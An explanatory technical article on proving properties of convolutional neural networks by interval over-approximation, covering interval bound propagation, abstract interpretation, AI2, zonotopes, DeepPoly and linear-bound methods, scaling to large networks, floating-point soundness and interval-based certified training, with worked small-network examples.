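# Interval abstraction of convolutional neural networks: extracting formal models by over-approximation

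## Convolutional networks, interval bounds and sound over-approximation

A convolutional neural network is a function that takes an image, as a grid of numbers, and returns a few numbers about it, such as a score for each kind of object, a steering angle, or the corners of a box around a runway. Its weights are learned from example images. Nobody writes down the rule that the trained network follows, and testing shows only how it behaves on the test images. Formal verification aims to prove that a statement holds for every input in a set, which is usually infinite.

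Interval abstraction is one of the simplest ways to attempt such a proof. An analyser computes a lower and an upper bound for each number the network computes, and these bounds hold for every input in the set. Together the intervals form a box, which stands in for all or part of the network during the proof. The box is an over-approximation because it allows everything the network can do and usually some things it cannot. A property proved for the box therefore also holds for the network, but a failed proof does not show that the network lacks the property, because the extra behaviour may have caused the failure.

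Researchers most often try to prove local robustness. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, takes a greyscale image c with the label 1 and asks whether the network also returns label 1 for every image in which each pixel differs from the corresponding pixel of c by at most 0.1. These images already form a box, with one interval per pixel.

### The layers

A fully connected layer takes a vector x and returns Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of constants called biases. Each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, plus a bias.

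A convolutional layer also computes weighted sums, but each sum covers only a small window of the input, and every window uses the same weights, called the kernel. In Albarghouthi's example, a kernel of size two applied to four inputs gives three outputs, one each for (x1, x2), (x2, x3) and (x3, x4). On images, the windows are patches of pixels. A layer applies many kernels to the same input, and the outputs of each kernel form a channel.

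Sliding a kernel along an input is equivalent to multiplying the input by a matrix in which most entries are zero and the others repeat, so any rule for bounding a weighted sum also applies to a convolution. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) represents a small convolution from seven neurons to five as a 5 × 7 matrix of coefficients. A window of three produces that shape, with only 15 of the 35 entries non-zero and only three distinct values among them.

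The activation functions between the weighted sums are most often rectified linear units (ReLUs), which return max(0, x). A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. Max-pooling layers return the largest value in each window, which shrinks the grid. All of these operations are piecewise linear, so the input space divides into regions within which the whole network is a single weighted sum. The number of regions makes the network difficult to analyse.

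### Why exact proofs do not scale

If the state of every ReLU, active or inactive, were fixed, the network would reduce to one weighted sum, and the search for a violating input would become a linear programme, which computers solve quickly. But n ReLUs allow up to 2^n combinations of states. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) observed in *Reluplex* that a direct encoding of the problem runs into this exponential growth in practice as well as in theory. Their algorithm delays deciding the state of a ReLU for as long as it can, and often never has to decide. They used it to prove properties of 45 prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, such as that the network always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Each of those networks has 300 ReLUs. The three convolutional networks that Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained for *On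 the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* range from about 8,300 to 230,000 hidden units on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour photographs.

A better algorithm would probably not remove the explosion. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete questions are the hardest in the class, and nobody has found an algorithm that solves any of them in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

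The argument uses 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula built from three-part "or" clauses can be made true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3) equals 1 when at least one of the three inputs is 1, and 0 when all three are 0, so a single ReLU computes a clause. A final unit adds up the clauses. For inputs of 0 and 1, this sum can reach the number of clauses exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast verifier could also solve 3SAT quickly. The proof must also handle inputs between 0 and 1, because a network's inputs are real numbers. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found a flaw in how the 2017 proof did this, and another in its argument that a short certificate always exists. They repaired both, and the result still holds.

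The problem stays NP-hard even for severely restricted networks. Sälzer and Lange showed this for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, zero, one positive). Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, proved the same for networks only four units wide whose inputs range over a convex region such as a box. If the output of such a network feeds back as its next input, with no limit on the number of steps, then whether it ever reaches a given region is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers correctly for every network. This kind of feedback occurs in closed-loop systems, such as a car whose steering changes what its camera sees next.

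Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, showed that even approximating the maximum output of a ReLU network within any constant factor is NP-hard. Therefore, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time bounding method, including interval arithmetic, can guarantee a bound within a fixed factor of the true maximum on every network.

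These are worst-case results, and a particular network may be much easier to verify. Sälzer and Lange's proof also implies that the question is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. The ReLUs whose state is undetermined make the search slow, and bounds that are quick to compute can settle many of them before it begins.

A verification method is sound if it never declares a property proved when the property is false, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question it accepts. Reluplex is both, but its running time is exponential in the worst case. Interval methods are sound and fast but incomplete. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), the best current verifiers use approximate bounds to speed up a complete search.

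### Abstract interpretation

The interval method is based on abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 to analyse ordinary computer programs. In abstract interpretation, a program is run on descriptions of sets of values instead of single values. The kind of description used is called the abstract domain, and boxes are the simplest useful domain.

Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, define sound abstraction for neural networks. Let C be a set of possible values for some neurons. An abstraction function α maps C to a description α(C), and a concretisation function γ maps a description to the set of all values that fit it. The abstraction is sound if C ⊆ γ(α(C)), meaning that the description covers every value in C. In their example, two neurons can take the values (0, 1) or (3,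 −9). The smallest box containing both points is [0, 3] × [−9, 1], which also contains (1, 0) and infinitely many other points that the neurons never take.

The second ingredient is the abstract transformer, a version of a layer that takes a description and returns a description. T# denotes what the real layer does to a set of values, and T denotes its abstract counterpart. T is sound if T#(γ(D)) ⊆ γ(T(D)) for every description D, meaning that every output the layer can produce from values that fit D must fit T(D). In the box above, applying a ReLU to the second neuron turns [−9, 1] into [0, 1].

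If each layer's transformer is sound, then running them one after another is sound for the whole network, so an analyst can build a verifier layer by layer. If the final description lies inside the set of acceptable outputs, the property holds for every input in the original box. Otherwise, the analysis returns "unknown". A verifier may also find a concrete input that violates the property, which disproves it.

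The proofs above, like most in this field, are for real arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Albarghouthi cites work showing that a network proved robust over the reals may not be robust in its bit-level behaviour, so a careful implementation also has to track rounding errors.

### The interval rules

For a weighted sum it helps to describe each interval by its centre and its radius (half its width). With a vector c of centres and a vector r of radii, the output intervals of the layer Wx + b have

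c' = Wc + b and r' = |W|r,

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The reasoning takes one line. Each input is its centre plus a deviation of at most its radius, and the deviations push an output furthest when each has the sign of its weight, in which case they add up to the sum of |weight| × radius. For 3x + 2y with x in [5, 10] and y in [20, 30], the centres are 7.5 and 25 and the radii 2.5 and 5. The output has centre 72.5 and radius 17.5, hence the interval [55, 90]. Both ends are attainable.

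In a convolutional layer, the rule amounts to two ordinary convolutions, one applying the kernel to the centres and the other applying the kernel's absolute values to the radii.

ReLU is monotone, so it maps the input interval [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. If l ≥ 0, the unit is active throughout the box, and if u ≤ 0, it is inactive throughout. If l < 0 < u, the unit is unstable, meaning that the bounds do not determine its state. Max-pooling is also monotone, so the maximum of a window of values with intervals [l1, u1], …, [lk, uk] lies in [max li, max ui]. For example, [0, 3] and [1, 2] give [1, 3].

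Propagating a box through a network with these rules is called interval bound propagation (IBP). Gowal and colleagues estimate that it takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network, so it can handle networks too large for exact methods. In a robustness query, if the lower bound on the correct class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score, the network classifies every image in the box correctly.

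### An example with two pixels

Each of these rules gives the tightest possible interval for a single output of a single layer. Composing the rules may not give tight intervals, and a network with two inputs illustrates why.

Let two pixels x0 and x1 each lie in [0, 1]. A convolutional layer with two kernels, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), produces two channels, x0 − x1 and x1 − x0. Each passes through a ReLU, and a final layer adds the results:

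y = ReLU(x0 − x1) + ReLU(x1 − x0) = |x0 − x1|.

At most one of the two ReLUs is active at any input, and the active one contributes the absolute difference. The true range of y is therefore [0, 1].

In the interval computation, both inputs have centre 0.5 and radius 0.5. Each channel then has centre 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and radius 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which gives the interval [−1, 1]. This is exact, since x0 − x1 takes every value from −1 to 1. ReLU turns each interval into [0, 1], which is also exact. Adding the two intervals gives [0, 2], which is twice as wide as the true range. The looseness, meaning the width of the computed interval divided by the width of the true range, is therefore 2.

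Although each step was done carefully, the box lost the dependency between the two channels. Before the ReLUs, the channels are negatives of each other, so after the ReLUs at least one of them is always zero. The possible pairs of values therefore lie on an L-shaped line along the two axes. The box around that line is the full unit square, which includes the corner (1, 1), where both channels are at their maximum. In a smaller example from Albarghouthi, x lies in [0, 1] and intervals bound the sum of x and −x by [−1, 1], although the sum is always 0. Relational domains, which record how quantities depend on each other, avoid some of this loss but need more computation. Deep networks contain many thousands of such dependencies, and the losses usually compound from layer to layer.

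Suppose the safety requirement is y ≤ 1.5. The network satisfies it by a clear margin, but the computed interval reaches 2, so the analysis is inconclusive. The point (1, 1) in the square gives y = 2 and seems to violate the requirement, but it is a spurious counterexample. The first channel reaches 1 only when x0 = 1 and x1 = 0, and the second only when x0 = 0 and x1 = 1, so no image produces both values.

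The analysis can also be inconclusive when the requirement is false. For y ≤ 0.9 the interval is still [0, 2], but running the actual network on x0 = 1, x1 = 0 returns y = 1, which violates the requirement. When the analysis is inconclusive, a verifier can therefore either try concrete inputs to look for a real counterexample or make the abstract model more precise.

### Refinement by splitting

Refinement makes the abstract model more precise after a failure. Its simplest form splits the input box into pieces and analyses each one separately. If the pieces cover the box and the property holds on every piece, it holds on the whole box. Splitting x0 at 0.5 is enough to prove the requirement y ≤ 1.5.

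| Input box | x0 − x1 | x1 − x0 | After the ReLUs | Interval for y | True range of y | Looseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x0 in [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | [0, 1] and [0, 1] | [0, 2] | [0, 1] | 2 |
| x0 in [0, 0.5] | [−1, 0.5] | [−0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5] and [0, 1] | [0, 1.5] | [0, 1] | 1.5 |
| x0 in [0.5, 1] | [−0.5, 1] | [−1, 0.5] | [0, 1] and [0, 0.5] | [0, 1.5] | [0, 1] | 1.5 |

Both halves give y ≤ 1.5, which completes the proof. Splitting works here because a narrower range for x0 limits how far apart the two channels' separate worst cases can be. On the left half, the first channel can no longer exceed 0.5, because that would need an x0 above 0.5.

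If x0 is split into n equal slices, the upper bound on each slice is 1 + 1/n. Ten slices are therefore enough to prove y ≤ 1.1, but no number of slices of x0 alone proves y ≤ 1, which is also true. Halving both x0 and x1 does prove it. On the quarter where x0 ≤ 0.5 ≤ x1, the first channel is never positive and the second is never negative, so both ReLUs are stable and the interval [0, 1] is exact. On the quarter where both pixels are at most 0.5, the interval is also [0, 1]. The true range there is [0, 0.5], so the upper bound is loose by a factor of two, but a proof only needs bounds tight enough for the property in question, and this one is enough for y ≤ 1. The other two quarters are symmetric to these.

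Each input whose interval is cut in half doubles the number of boxes. Two pixels give four boxes, and a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels, which has 784 inputs, gives 2^784. Splitting is practical when there are few inputs, or when cutting a handful of them is enough.

The alternative is to split on the ReLUs. Each unstable ReLU yields two cases, active and inactive, and each case adds a linear constraint that a solver can use. The two-pixel network has four cases. If both units are active, then x0 ≥ x1 and x1 ≥ x0, so the pixels are equal and y = 0. The same holds if both are inactive. In the other two cases y is x0 − x1 or x1 − x0, which is at most 1. This proves the exact bound y ≤ 1. On a larger network the same procedure is still complete, with a worst case of 2^n cases. Computing a quick bound, splitting only where it fails, and repeating is called branch and bound. *Branch and Bound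 for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) sets Reluplex alongside other methods of this kind. Interval bounds are useful inside such a search because it never has to split a ReLU that they prove stable. In the two-pixel network they don't help at first, because both units are unstable on the full box.

### Safety-critical sub-components

An analyst does not have to abstract the whole network, because a safety requirement usually concerns a few quantities, such as the direction a car steers, the runway position a detector reports, or whether the brakes receive an obstacle warning. The safety-critical sub-component is the part of a network or system whose output directly affects whether such a requirement is met. It may be the last few layers of a network, a single output, or a whole perception module inside a vehicle.

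One way to use intervals is to keep a sub-component of the network unchanged and replace everything before it with an interval for each of its inputs. The layer where the network is split is called the cut layer. In the two-pixel network, one could cut after the ReLUs, discard the convolution, and keep only the final sum, with two inputs in [0, 1]. This tiny abstract model gives y in [0, 2], as before, and an analyst could tighten it by adding the constraint that the two inputs never sum to more than 1. The other way is to replace the sub-component itself with an interval for its output, so that the rest of the system (a controller, the vehicle's motion) can be analysed without a neural network.

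Either way, the proof is sound only if the intervals contain every value that the missing part can produce on the inputs in question. Bounds computed by interval arithmetic on the network satisfy this by construction. If the bounds come from recorded data instead, the proof also assumes that future values will stay inside the recorded range.

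## AI2: interval analysis of whole image classifiers

In *AI2* (2018), Gehr, Mirman and colleagues at ETH Zurich applied abstract interpretation, then about forty years old, to deep image classifiers. They reported that their analyser, also called AI2, was the first sound analyser to handle convolutional networks, and they ran it on networks with up to 53,000 neurons. AI2 passes one description of a set of images through the network, layer by layer. If the description is a box, this amounts to the interval bound propagation (IBP) of the previous section. AI2 also accepts richer shapes, so its experiments measure how much precision a box loses compared with them on the same network and the same question.

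### Encoding the layers

AI2 rewrites every layer as a conditional affine transformation, which is a list of cases that each have a condition and a weighted sum. The first case whose condition holds gives the output. A condition may only compare two values, or one value with zero.

A convolution needs one case, its matrix. For a 4 × 4 image and a 2 × 2 kernel, this matrix has sixteen columns and nine rows, one row per window. A ReLU needs two cases. If the value is at least zero, the vector stays the same, and otherwise a matrix sets that entry to zero. AI2 applies the ReLUs of a layer one at a time. For max-pooling, it first reorders the vector so that the values of each window are adjacent, then uses one case per value in the window. In the window (0, 1, 2, −4), the third value is the largest, so the third case applies, which keeps the 2 and removes the other values.

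For a set of values, several cases can apply at once. AI2 then cuts the shape with each condition (the meet), applies the matching weighted sum to each piece, and encloses the results in one shape (the join). For example, a ReLU with input [−1, 1] splits into [−1, 0] and [0, 1], the pieces become {0} and [0, 1], and their join is [0, 1]. On boxes, this procedure gives the same results as the ordinary interval rules for ReLU and max-pooling. AI2 uses it because any domain with a sound weighted sum, meet and join then fits into the same analyser.

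### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of noise terms ε1, ε2, …, each of which ranges over an interval such as [−1, 1]. Quantities can share noise terms, so a zonotope can represent how they vary together, which a box cannot.

Gehr and colleagues illustrate the difference with four points, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and the weighted sum y = 2x1 − x2. Its values at the four points are −1, 1, −1 and 2, so the property y ≥ −2 holds. The smallest box around the points is [0, 2] × [1, 3], and interval arithmetic on it gives y in [−3, 3], which is too wide. Their zonotope is

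x1 = 1 + ½ε1 + ½ε2 and x2 = 2 + ½ε1 + ½ε3.

Substituting gives y = ½ε1 + ε2 − ½ε3, which lies in [−2, 2], so the property holds. The shared term ε1 represents the tendency of x1 and x2 to rise together, so part of it cancels in the subtraction.

Weighted sums, and therefore convolutions, are exact on zonotopes. The analysis loses precision at unstable ReLUs, because a ReLU folds the shape along an axis and the result is usually not a zonotope, so AI2 has to enclose it in a new one. When Gehr and colleagues continue their example through a ReLU, the enclosing zonotope contains points at which the ReLU's output is negative. AI2 therefore cannot prove that this output is at least zero, which a box would prove. Zonotopes are usually tighter than boxes, but they do worse on some properties.

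AI2 offers two more precise options. General polyhedra allow any set of linear constraints, but they took several days even on the smallest networks in the experiments. The other keeps up to N zonotopes instead of one, so that the active and inactive cases of a ReLU can stay separate for a while. When there are more than N, AI2 merges pairs, starting with those whose centres are closest.

### What a proved query means

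To check whether a network gives the label L to every image in a set X, AI2 uses the shape it has computed after the last layer. For each other label, it intersects this shape with the set of outputs where that label's score is at least as high as L's. If all these intersections are empty, the network gives the label L to every image in X.

In one example, Gehr and colleagues take a handwritten 8 with 84 nearly white pixels and let each of those pixels brighten independently, up to pure white. With 64-bit pixel values, this gives more than 10^1154 images, and one pass of AI2 proved that the network classifies all of them as an 8.

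The guarantee also covers only this one image and this one kind of change. It does not show that the label is right, since a network that labels every brightened version of an 8 as a 3 also satisfies the definition of robustness. If a cut is not empty, AI2's result is inconclusive.

### Experiments with boxes and zonotopes

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. For each dataset, Gehr and colleagues trained seven fully connected networks with between 60 and 1,800 neurons, and one convolutional network with four convolutional layers, two max-pooling layers and three fully connected layers.

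All queries allowed brightening. For a bound δ, every pixel with a value of at least 1 − δ could independently take any value from its original one up to 1, while the other pixels stayed fixed. Ten images and six values of δ from 0.001 to 0.085 gave 60 queries per dataset. For each image, the region for a small δ lies inside the region for a larger one, so the 60 queries are not independent evidence. The regions are much smaller than in the usual robustness query, in which every pixel may change. For the 8 above, nine in ten pixels stay fixed.

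On the convolutional networks, AI2 finished within a minute and a half for MNIST and within an hour for CIFAR-10. It proved every query at δ = 0.001 and at least one at δ = 0.085. On the MNIST network, boxes proved nothing from δ = 0.025 upwards, while zonotopes proved 80% of the queries at 0.025 and at 0.045. The network was therefore robust on most of these images, even though the box analysis could not prove it. On the CIFAR-10 network, the gap between boxes and zonotopes was smaller, and both proved the same queries at the two largest bounds. One possible reason is that photographs contain fewer nearly white pixels than scanned digits, which would leave few pixels to brighten.

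On the largest fully connected network, which has nine layers of 200 neurons, boxes proved 11 of 60 queries for MNIST and 25 of 60 for CIFAR-10, while single zonotopes proved 43 and 35. Sets of up to 64 zonotopes proved more, though Gehr and colleagues' figures for MNIST do not quite agree. Their comparison with Reluplex gives a total of 45, but they also report a gain over single zonotopes at each of four values of δ, which would mean at least 47.

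Reluplex, which did not support convolutions, proved none of the 60 queries on that network within an hour each. On a network with six layers of 200 neurons, it proved 3 queries, while AI2 proved 57 using sets of 64 zonotopes. Reluplex did disprove some queries on the largest network and returned real counterexamples, which AI2 cannot do.

The same paper also uses AI2 to compare defences against adversarial attacks. The fast gradient sign method attacks a network by moving an image in one computed direction that is likely to make the network fail. The images it can reach from one starting point form a line segment, which a zonotope, unlike a box, captures exactly. For 20 random MNIST images, Gehr and colleagues searched for the longest segment that AI2 could prove safe. The average length was 0.026 for the ordinary network, and 0.031 and 0.042 for networks trained with two defences against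 this attack. For a network trained against a stronger attack with many small steps, it was 0.209. Training made a larger difference here than anything in the analysis. The next section covers training for tight bounds.

### Symbolic intervals and linear bounds

Verifiers after AI2 mostly replaced general-purpose shapes with descriptions designed for neural networks. ReluVal, which Shiqi Wang and colleagues published in 2018, uses symbolic intervals. Its lower and upper bounds are formulas in the network's inputs instead of numbers, so a sum such as x + (−x) cancels to 0. At most unstable ReLUs, however, ReluVal replaces the formulas with plain numbers and loses the dependency. In the two-pixel network y = ReLU(x0 − x1) + ReLU(x1 − x0) of the previous section, both ReLUs are unstable on the full input box, so symbolic intervals give [0, 2], the same as a box. ReluVal then splits the input,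 which makes more ReLUs stable and preserves more of the formulas.

Linear bounds also carry a formula through the unstable ReLU. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, which stores a numerical interval for each neuron, along with one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound in terms of earlier neurons. It allows only one linear bound in each direction because the number of constraints could otherwise grow exponentially with depth.

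Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies in [l, u], with l < 0 < u. The upper bound is the straight line through the two ends of the ReLU's graph,

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For the lower bound, DeepPoly uses either 0 or z, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines. This is 0 when u ≤ −l. To bound a neuron, it replaces each earlier neuron in the formula with that neuron's own linear bound, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs remain. These substitutions can cancel terms before DeepPoly applies the interval rule for weighted sums, which it does only once. IBP applies the rule at every layer and discards the dependencies each time.

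The two-pixel network shows the cancellation. Let a = x0 − x1, which lies in [−1, 1]. With l = −1 and u = 1 the upper lines are

ReLU(a) ≤ (a + 1)/2 and ReLU(−a) ≤ (1 − a)/2.

Adding them cancels a and gives y ≤ 1. Both lower bounds are 0, so the result is [0, 1], which is the exact range. The box needed four pieces to prove y ≤ 1, while DeepPoly proves it without splitting.

The same line also works for zonotopes. The graph of the ReLU lies between a/2 and (a + 1)/2, so ReLU(a) = a/2 + ¼ + ¼η1, where η1 is a new noise term in [−1, 1]. The other ReLU becomes −a/2 + ¼ + ¼η2, and the sum is again in [0, 1].

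The computed bounds are not always exact. Singh and colleagues work through a small network whose inputs x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1] and whose first hidden layer computes ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x1 − x2). The next neuron adds these two values, so its true range is [0, 2]. Each ReLU has an input z in [−2, 2], so its upper line is z/2 + 1. The two lines sum to x1 + 2, which gives an upper bound of 3 instead of 2. The table compares the four kinds of bound on both examples, and the strip above shows the zonotopes.

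| Method | Two-pixel network (true range [0, 1]) | Network of Singh and colleagues, sum of the first two ReLUs (true range [0, 2]) |
|---|---|---|
| Box | [0, 2], looseness 2 | [0, 4], looseness 2 |
| Symbolic interval | [0, 2], looseness 2 | [0, 4], looseness 2 |
| Zonotope | [0, 1], exact | [−1, 3], looseness 2 |
| Linear bounds (DeepPoly) | [0, 1], exact | [0, 3], looseness 1.5 |

Linear bounds also help determine which output score is higher. In the network of Singh and colleagues, DeepPoly bounds the first score by [1, 5.5] and the second by [0, 2]. These intervals overlap, so they do not show which score is higher. However, the formulas for the two scores share a term that cancels when the second is subtracted from the first, leaving one plus a neuron's value, which is never negative. The first score is therefore always larger by at least 1.

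CROWN, another method from 2018, uses linear bounds of the same kind. For an unstable ReLU, αz is a valid lower bound for every slope α between 0 and 1, so CROWN's successor, alpha-CROWN, chooses the slopes by gradient descent to tighten the final bound. The choice can matter even in the two-pixel network, where slopes α1 and α2 give the lower bound y ≥ (α1 − α2)a. This bound is 0, the true minimum, if the slopes are equal, but only −1 if one is 1 and the other 0.

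### Two sources of loss

Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, separate two sources of the remaining looseness. Geometric loss comes from enclosing the true set of values that enter a layer's ReLUs in a larger, simpler set such as a box. Functional loss is the further error from bounding the ReLUs by linear functions over that simpler set.

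The network of Singh and colleagues shows only the first kind of loss. The pairs (x1 + x2, x1 − x2) fill a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The box around it is the square [−2, 2] × [−2, 2], whose corner (2, 2) no input can reach. DeepPoly's upper lines must still hold at that corner, where the two ReLUs add up to 4. Any linear function that holds on the whole square gives a bound of at least 3 on the diamond. A bound that only had to hold on the diamond could be the constant 2, which is exact, so all of the excess comes from the box and better lines would not remove it. The poor choice of slopes in the two-pixel network, which gave −1 where 0 was available, is a functional loss.

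Chiu and colleagues show that alpha-CROWN has no functional loss at a single layer, meaning that some choice of slopes always gives the true minimum over the box. Its loss there is geometric, and is especially large when the query limits the Euclidean length of the change to an image instead of the change to each pixel. The possible changes then form a ball, and the corners of the box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

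Their remedy keeps the weight matrix in the description of the enclosing set, which is the box restricted to points that the layer can produce from an ellipsoid around its inputs. The method chooses the slopes to suit that smaller set. On one convolutional MNIST network, trained against attacks, alpha-CROWN proved robustness for none of the test images at a Euclidean radius of 0.25. The new method proved it for 90.5%, and for 96.5% when combined with branch and bound. Attacks succeeded on 1.5% of the images, so no sound verifier could have exceeded 98.5%. On a CIFAR-10 network the corresponding shares were 0.5%, 39.5% and 49%, with a ceiling of 63.5%. For per-pixel rather than Euclidean changes, a box describes the first layer's input exactly, so the advantage may well be smaller.

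### Millions of neurons

Precise analyses were long limited to networks much smaller than those in use. IBP scales to larger networks, and existing libraries already ran it on VGG-16, an image classifier with 13.6 million neurons. Linear bounds are harder to scale because they undo a convolution's weight sharing, which lets a computer store the kernel only once. Each unstable ReLU has its own slope, so after DeepPoly substitutes backwards through a layer of them, the coefficients differ between windows. For a 32 × 32 grid of outputs, storing a separate set of coefficients for each window takes 1,024 times as much storage.

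*Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* presents Scepter, a system that removes much of the overhead. The pattern of zero and shared coefficients depends mostly on the network's architecture and hardly at all on its weights or the query. Ordinary implementations recompute this pattern between the numerical steps of every run, which leaves the graphics processor idle. Scepter computes it once per architecture and generates a program that contains little except the arithmetic. It completed the DeepPoly analysis on ResNet50, which has 2.94 million neurons, and on VGG-16. The largest network that any competing DeepPoly implementation completed had about 968,000 neurons. α,β-CROWN, a leading complete verifier, ran out of memory on ResNet50 and out of time on VGG-16.

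An analysis can finish without proving a property. For these two networks, the comparison with other systems covers completed runs, time and memory, but not the width of the bounds or the number of images certified. A single run of Scepter is faster than one of ordinary DeepPoly but computes the same bounds. Bounds tend to loosen with depth, so on a network as deep as ResNet50 they could easily be too wide to prove anything at useful perturbation sizes.

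Faster bound computation does lead to more proofs when splitting the input is practical. On 80 stability properties of a neural controller for a quadrotor drone, DeepPoly with input splitting proved all 80 within 19 seconds each when Scepter computed the bounds. With auto_LiRPA, a widely used library, the same procedure solved 12 in 25 seconds each. Scepter processed a median of 6.27 million pieces of the input region per second. The difference was almost zero on a second set of 36 controller queries, with 33 solved against 32. Splitting every input remains infeasible for image classifiers, because a controller has far fewer inputs.

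### Three methods on one network

*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) directly compares IBP, DeepPoly and alpha-CROWN on a convolutional decoder rather than a classifier. The decoder rebuilds an image from a noisy radio signal. Each query tests whether the average error of the rebuilt image stays below a threshold for every disturbance within given limits. Ten images, five noise levels and seven thresholds gave 350 queries.

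A slight error in the receiver's channel estimate rotates all 256 transmitted symbols by the same unknown angle of up to ten degrees. Le and colleagues posed each query in two ways. The first puts a separate interval around each symbol, which loses the fact that the angle is shared. The second gives the verifier the rotation as an extra input and applies it to every symbol with an exact linear layer.

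IBP proved none of the queries with either separate intervals or the shared rotation. DeepPoly and alpha-CROWN proved the same queries as each other, 19 of 350 with separate intervals and 192 of 350 with the shared rotation. DeepPoly took about 0.10 seconds per query and alpha-CROWN about 0.11, because every query that alpha-CROWN proved passed in its first round, before it tuned any slopes. On this network, tuning the ReLU slopes therefore proved no additional queries, while replacing the unnecessary separate intervals with the shared rotation increased the number of proofs about tenfold. Without retraining the decoder to limit how strongly it amplifies changes in its input, none of the three methods proved any query.

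The application also allows a rough check of how loose the proved bound is. Le and colleagues sent 300 transmissions between two real radios, and for each of the ten images the worst error they observed was between 38% and 65% of the bound. The bound was probably somewhat tighter than these percentages suggest, since the sample may have missed the worst case.

### Floating-point arithmetic

The mismatch between proofs over real numbers and computers that round, which the previous section mentioned, causes two separate problems.

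The verifier's own arithmetic has rounding errors. If a true upper bound is slightly above a threshold, rounding can put the computed bound slightly below it, and the verifier then wrongly reports the property as proved. The standard remedy is outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. This makes the intervals slightly wider but keeps them sound.

The second problem is that the network's own output differs slightly from that of the real-valued function in the proof. Interval arithmetic with outward rounding also covers this difference if it performs the same operations in the same order as the network. But the order of a long sum can change with the hardware or software library, and the rounded result changes with it. A verifier that uses linear bounds has to add an explicit margin for error, because it rearranges sums and cancels terms, which is exact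 for real numbers but only approximate for rounded ones.

Singh and colleagues designed DeepPoly to be sound for floating-point arithmetic and pointed out that Reluplex was not. However, the proof that Scepter reproduces DeepPoly's bounds assumes exact arithmetic. In 2025, researchers were still reporting that verifiers that are sound in theory can certify a property that the deployed floating-point network violates. Rounding errors are tiny, so they matter mainly when a network passes a check by a very small margin or when someone has deliberately built a network to exploit them.

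## Networks trained to keep interval bounds tight, and the limits of doing so

The methods so far change only the analysis and keep the network fixed. A developer can also change the network by including the interval bounds in the training loss. How much this training must tighten the bounds depends on how fast intervals widen in an ordinary network.

### How intervals widen with depth

A weighted sum with weight matrix W turns a vector r of interval radii into |W|r. If all inputs have the same radius, each output's radius is that radius times the sum of the absolute weights in its row of W. ReLUs never widen an interval, so after several layers the radius is at most the starting radius times the product of the layers' largest absolute row sums.

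If every row of |W| sums to 2 and no ReLU clips its interval, each layer doubles the radius, and ten layers multiply it by 2^10 = 1,024. A pixel change of 2/255, about 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, becomes a radius of about 8 in the class scores, which is often more than the gap between the scores.

This growth does not by itself make the bounds loose. Suppose a network has ten layers of two units, each layer's weight matrix W has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), and the biases keep every unit positive. The outputs then vary 1,024 times as widely as the inputs, and the intervals are exact. If the second row is (1, −1) instead, the rows of |W| still sum to 2, so the intervals are as wide as before. But every two layers now multiply each input by 2, apart from a constant shift, so the outputs vary only 32 times as widely as the inputs and the intervals are 1,024/32 = 32 times too wide. In every second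 layer, two copies of the same input cancel in the real network, while interval arithmetic adds their widths.

ReLUs slow the growth of interval widths, because the interval [−r, r] leaves a ReLU as [0, r], half as wide, and an interval entirely below zero becomes the single value 0. Narrow intervals can come from small weights, from weights whose effects do not cancel, or from units that stay inactive throughout the input box. Each of these restricts what the network can compute.

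### Training with interval bounds

Most current methods build on the training procedure of Gowal and colleagues, which Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe together with its later variants. For each training image, IBP training does the following:

1. It puts a box of radius ε around the image.
2. It pushes the box through the network with the interval rules, which gives an interval for each class score.
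3. It assembles the worst-case scores, taking the lower end of the interval for the correct class and the upper end for every other class.
4. It computes the loss from these scores and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Suppose a network with two classes gives an image a score of 3.5 for the correct class and 2 for the other. The ordinary loss is ln(1 + e^−1.5), about 0.20. If the intervals for these scores are [2, 5] and [1, 3], the worst-case scores are 2 and 3, and the loss is 1.31. No image in the box can have a higher loss. If new weights halve both radii and leave the centres unchanged, the worst-case scores become 2.75 and 2.5. The loss falls to 0.58, and the bounds now prove that the network classifies every image in the box correctly.

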